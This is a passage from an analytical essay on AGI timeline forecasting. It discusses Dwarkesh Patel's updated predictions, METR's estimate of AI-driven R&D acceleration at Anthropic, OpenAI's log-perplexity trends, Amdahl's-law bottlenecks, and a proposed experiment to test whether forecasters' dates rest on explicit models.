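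OpenAI's agents solved such a problem in September. In a 15 October interview covered by Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), Patel said that systems matching people "across all cognitive domains" were a couple of years away. In a November essay quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he added that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away and possibly a couple of months. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, after the interview, so it can't have started his new view, though it may have strengthened it.

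Whether the change was justified depends on how surprising the proofs should have been. To go from 28% to even odds, he needed evidence about 2.6 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Suppose he would have given AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by late 2026 if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The proof would then have raised his forecast to about 54%. Reaching 80% would have required evidence about ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030, and results from one field probably aren't that strong.

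The proofs support his forecast for AI research better than his forecast for every field. AI researchers often learn within days whether an idea works, so their subject is more like mathematics than like astronomy in the time of Copernicus, though unlike mathematicians they have to run experiments. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also compares deep learning to mathematics. He notes that deep learning relies more on experiments, but thinks an avalanche of discoveries is conceivable as soon as 2027 because the field has a history of missing simple ideas for years.

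Patel therefore updated in the right direction and by a defensible amount, though he had given no number in June that would let anyone check the update. To expect AI that matches experts in every field by 2030, he also has to assume that automated researchers will quickly solve continual learning.

In the October interview he also repeated a remark by someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months, because of inside information that they wouldn't disclose. Three weeks later, outsiders got a partial look at Anthropic's inside information.

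### How much AI research is done by AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of benchmark scores. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

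The estimate is fragile: Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both would make the speedup look larger than it is. Epoch AI had earlier found acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

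In 2019, commenters on Taylor's essay proposed having a trusted third party examine secret reasons, and METR's visit came close to that. It also showed the limits of the approach. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is quoted defending the company's redactions on the grounds that publishing the evidence would risk giving others "a road map". Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

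Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude models produced the ratings behind this figure, so an error in how they rate their own contribution would distort it. Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

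Such a projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% late that year. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same two points had reached 50% by October 2026 and gets to 90% around February 2027. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, a threshold that has already been passed on the S-shaped curve but not on the straight line.

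Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

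OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the log-perplexity of its models, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular jobs. Developers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). On OpenAI's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. The model that began to produce important mathematical results scored about 0.76, or 47%.

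Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. The score would take about five or six months to fall that far from 0.76 at the new rate, and roughly three years at the old one. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and says it wasn't clear beforehand that the earlier ones would appear at the scores they did. Forecasters can extend this curve, but they still have to guess which score corresponds to AGI, much as Cotra had to guess in 2020 how much computing power AGI would need.

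The measure also misses much of the improvement that comes from training after the prediction stage. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, because this later training produced nearly all the improvement between them. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes the earliest scores harder to compare. That change can't explain an acceleration that began in 2026, but the test data is limited, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact.

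OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. METR's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration is nearly the reverse. The companies may really differ, or benchmark scores may respond to AI's help sooner than log-perplexity does.

TasteVal more directly measures the ability to choose experiments, and the best model beat the human experts on it. But its problems were small and chosen for the test, so the results can't show whether AI would choose well in a year-long project where each experiment costs millions of dollars.

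The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth round of its LEAP surveys, in late 2025, to find out what people expected from AI that improves AI, but it asked mostly about indirect signs. The median expert expected the value of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030, and expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040. Anyone who thinks AI will soon automate research would consider these forecasts modest, but share prices and hiring also depend on interest rates and on whether there is an AI bubble. The institute also found that panelists who gave similar forecasts often had deeply different reasons for them and disagreed about how AI will develop.

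### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon limits the pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster, and people have to do the parts one after another, the whole process speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 12 times faster | Overall speedup if AI is instant |
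|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |

Anthropic's staff could therefore be right that they are 12 times as productive at the tasks they use AI for, even though the company improves its models only about twice as fast. If AI made them 12 times as productive at half of the process, the whole process would go roughly twice as fast. The 26% figure can't be used directly in the formula, since Claude also assists with work that people lead.

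Experiments are probably the most important remaining part. A researcher with ten times as many ideas still has to wait for chips to test them on, and may use the extra time to test worse ideas. The amount of finished code is an especially poor guide to progress. Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as many lines with Claude Mythos, but METR (2026) warned that research productivity is hard to infer from code output. New improvements may also get harder to find, which is an assumption in the AI Futures Model.

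The same formula explains why other people expect an explosion. If AI did its share of the work instantly, raising that share from 50% to 80% would increase the overall speedup from 2 to 5 times, and raising it from 95% to 99% would increase it from 20 to 100 times. On this view, a small effect so far doesn't rule out an explosion, because most of the gain comes when AI does nearly all the work. A doubled pace in 2026 fits the gradual, explosive and bottleneck views, whose predictions differ later. If AI did 80% of Anthropic's research and the company still improved its models only twice as fast as in 2025, the bottleneck view would look much stronger. It would look much weaker if the company were improving them four or five times as fast.

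### Testing whether forecasters use their models

None of this directly shows whether experts' dates rest on a model of progress. In a direct test, each forecaster would record in advance a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, under one agreed definition, and the model or reasoning behind it. For each of perhaps 40 possible observations due within eighteen months, the forecaster would also state how likely it is and what the AGI forecast would become if it did or didn't happen.

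Some results would be available immediately, because inconsistent answers are easy to spot. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2032 and a milestone a 40% chance of being reached. If they would raise their AGI forecast to 50% after the milestone was reached and keep it at 30% after a failure, their present forecast should be 38%, not 30%. Small inconsistencies like this are to be expected, but frequent large ones would suggest that the forecaster has no settled view of how the milestone relates to AGI.

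After the eighteen months, someone other than the forecaster would enter the new data into each filed model before the forecaster announces a revised date. The model's prediction would have to be more accurate than two simple guesses, that the forecaster won't change the date and that they will change it as much as everyone else did. If it is, the model is probably helping to produce the date. Forecasters who can't write down a model could still take part by filing only conditional predictions. If those predictions closely matched their later updates, that would be good evidence of the tacit knowledge that defenders of experts describe.

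The organisers could then compare scores on the 40 questions. Because people who build models may already be better informed or more careful, a fair comparison would require the organisers to choose at random which forecasters write a model first. The questions would also have to cover different areas, because if the errors on any two had a correlation of 0.3, all 40 would provide only about as much information as three independent questions.

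The organisers would also need to settle how to measure each observation. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version. A forecaster who had promised to revise a date when the speedup reached two could have argued for or against revising it. Mowshowitz notes, however, that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate is far enough above that range to make the direction of any update clear, and a conditional forecast would also have shown how large the update should be.

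Much of what the test needs already exists:

| Part of the test | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same people answering repeatedly, with scored questions | LEAP, which also collects written reasons | Models that other people can run |
| Conditional forecasts | The 2023 adversarial collaboration | Conditional forecasts of AGI dates, since these were about catastrophe |
| Public models alongside personal dates | The AI Futures Project's updates | Someone else to run the model before each revision |
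| Measurements of progress inside companies | METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI's log-perplexity scores | Regular figures that are comparable across companies |
| A randomly chosen group that writes models first | No known example | The whole experiment |

The Forecasting Research Institute has published the conditional forecasts and code from its collaboration as *adversarial-collab*, so organisers could adapt them instead of starting again. It also plans to find the LEAP panelists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and see what else they believe. Writing a model is also easier than it was. In his Thanksgiving newsletter, Mowshowitz recommends having an AI build a model that both sides of an argument can adjust, which would let forecasters with no programming experience take part.
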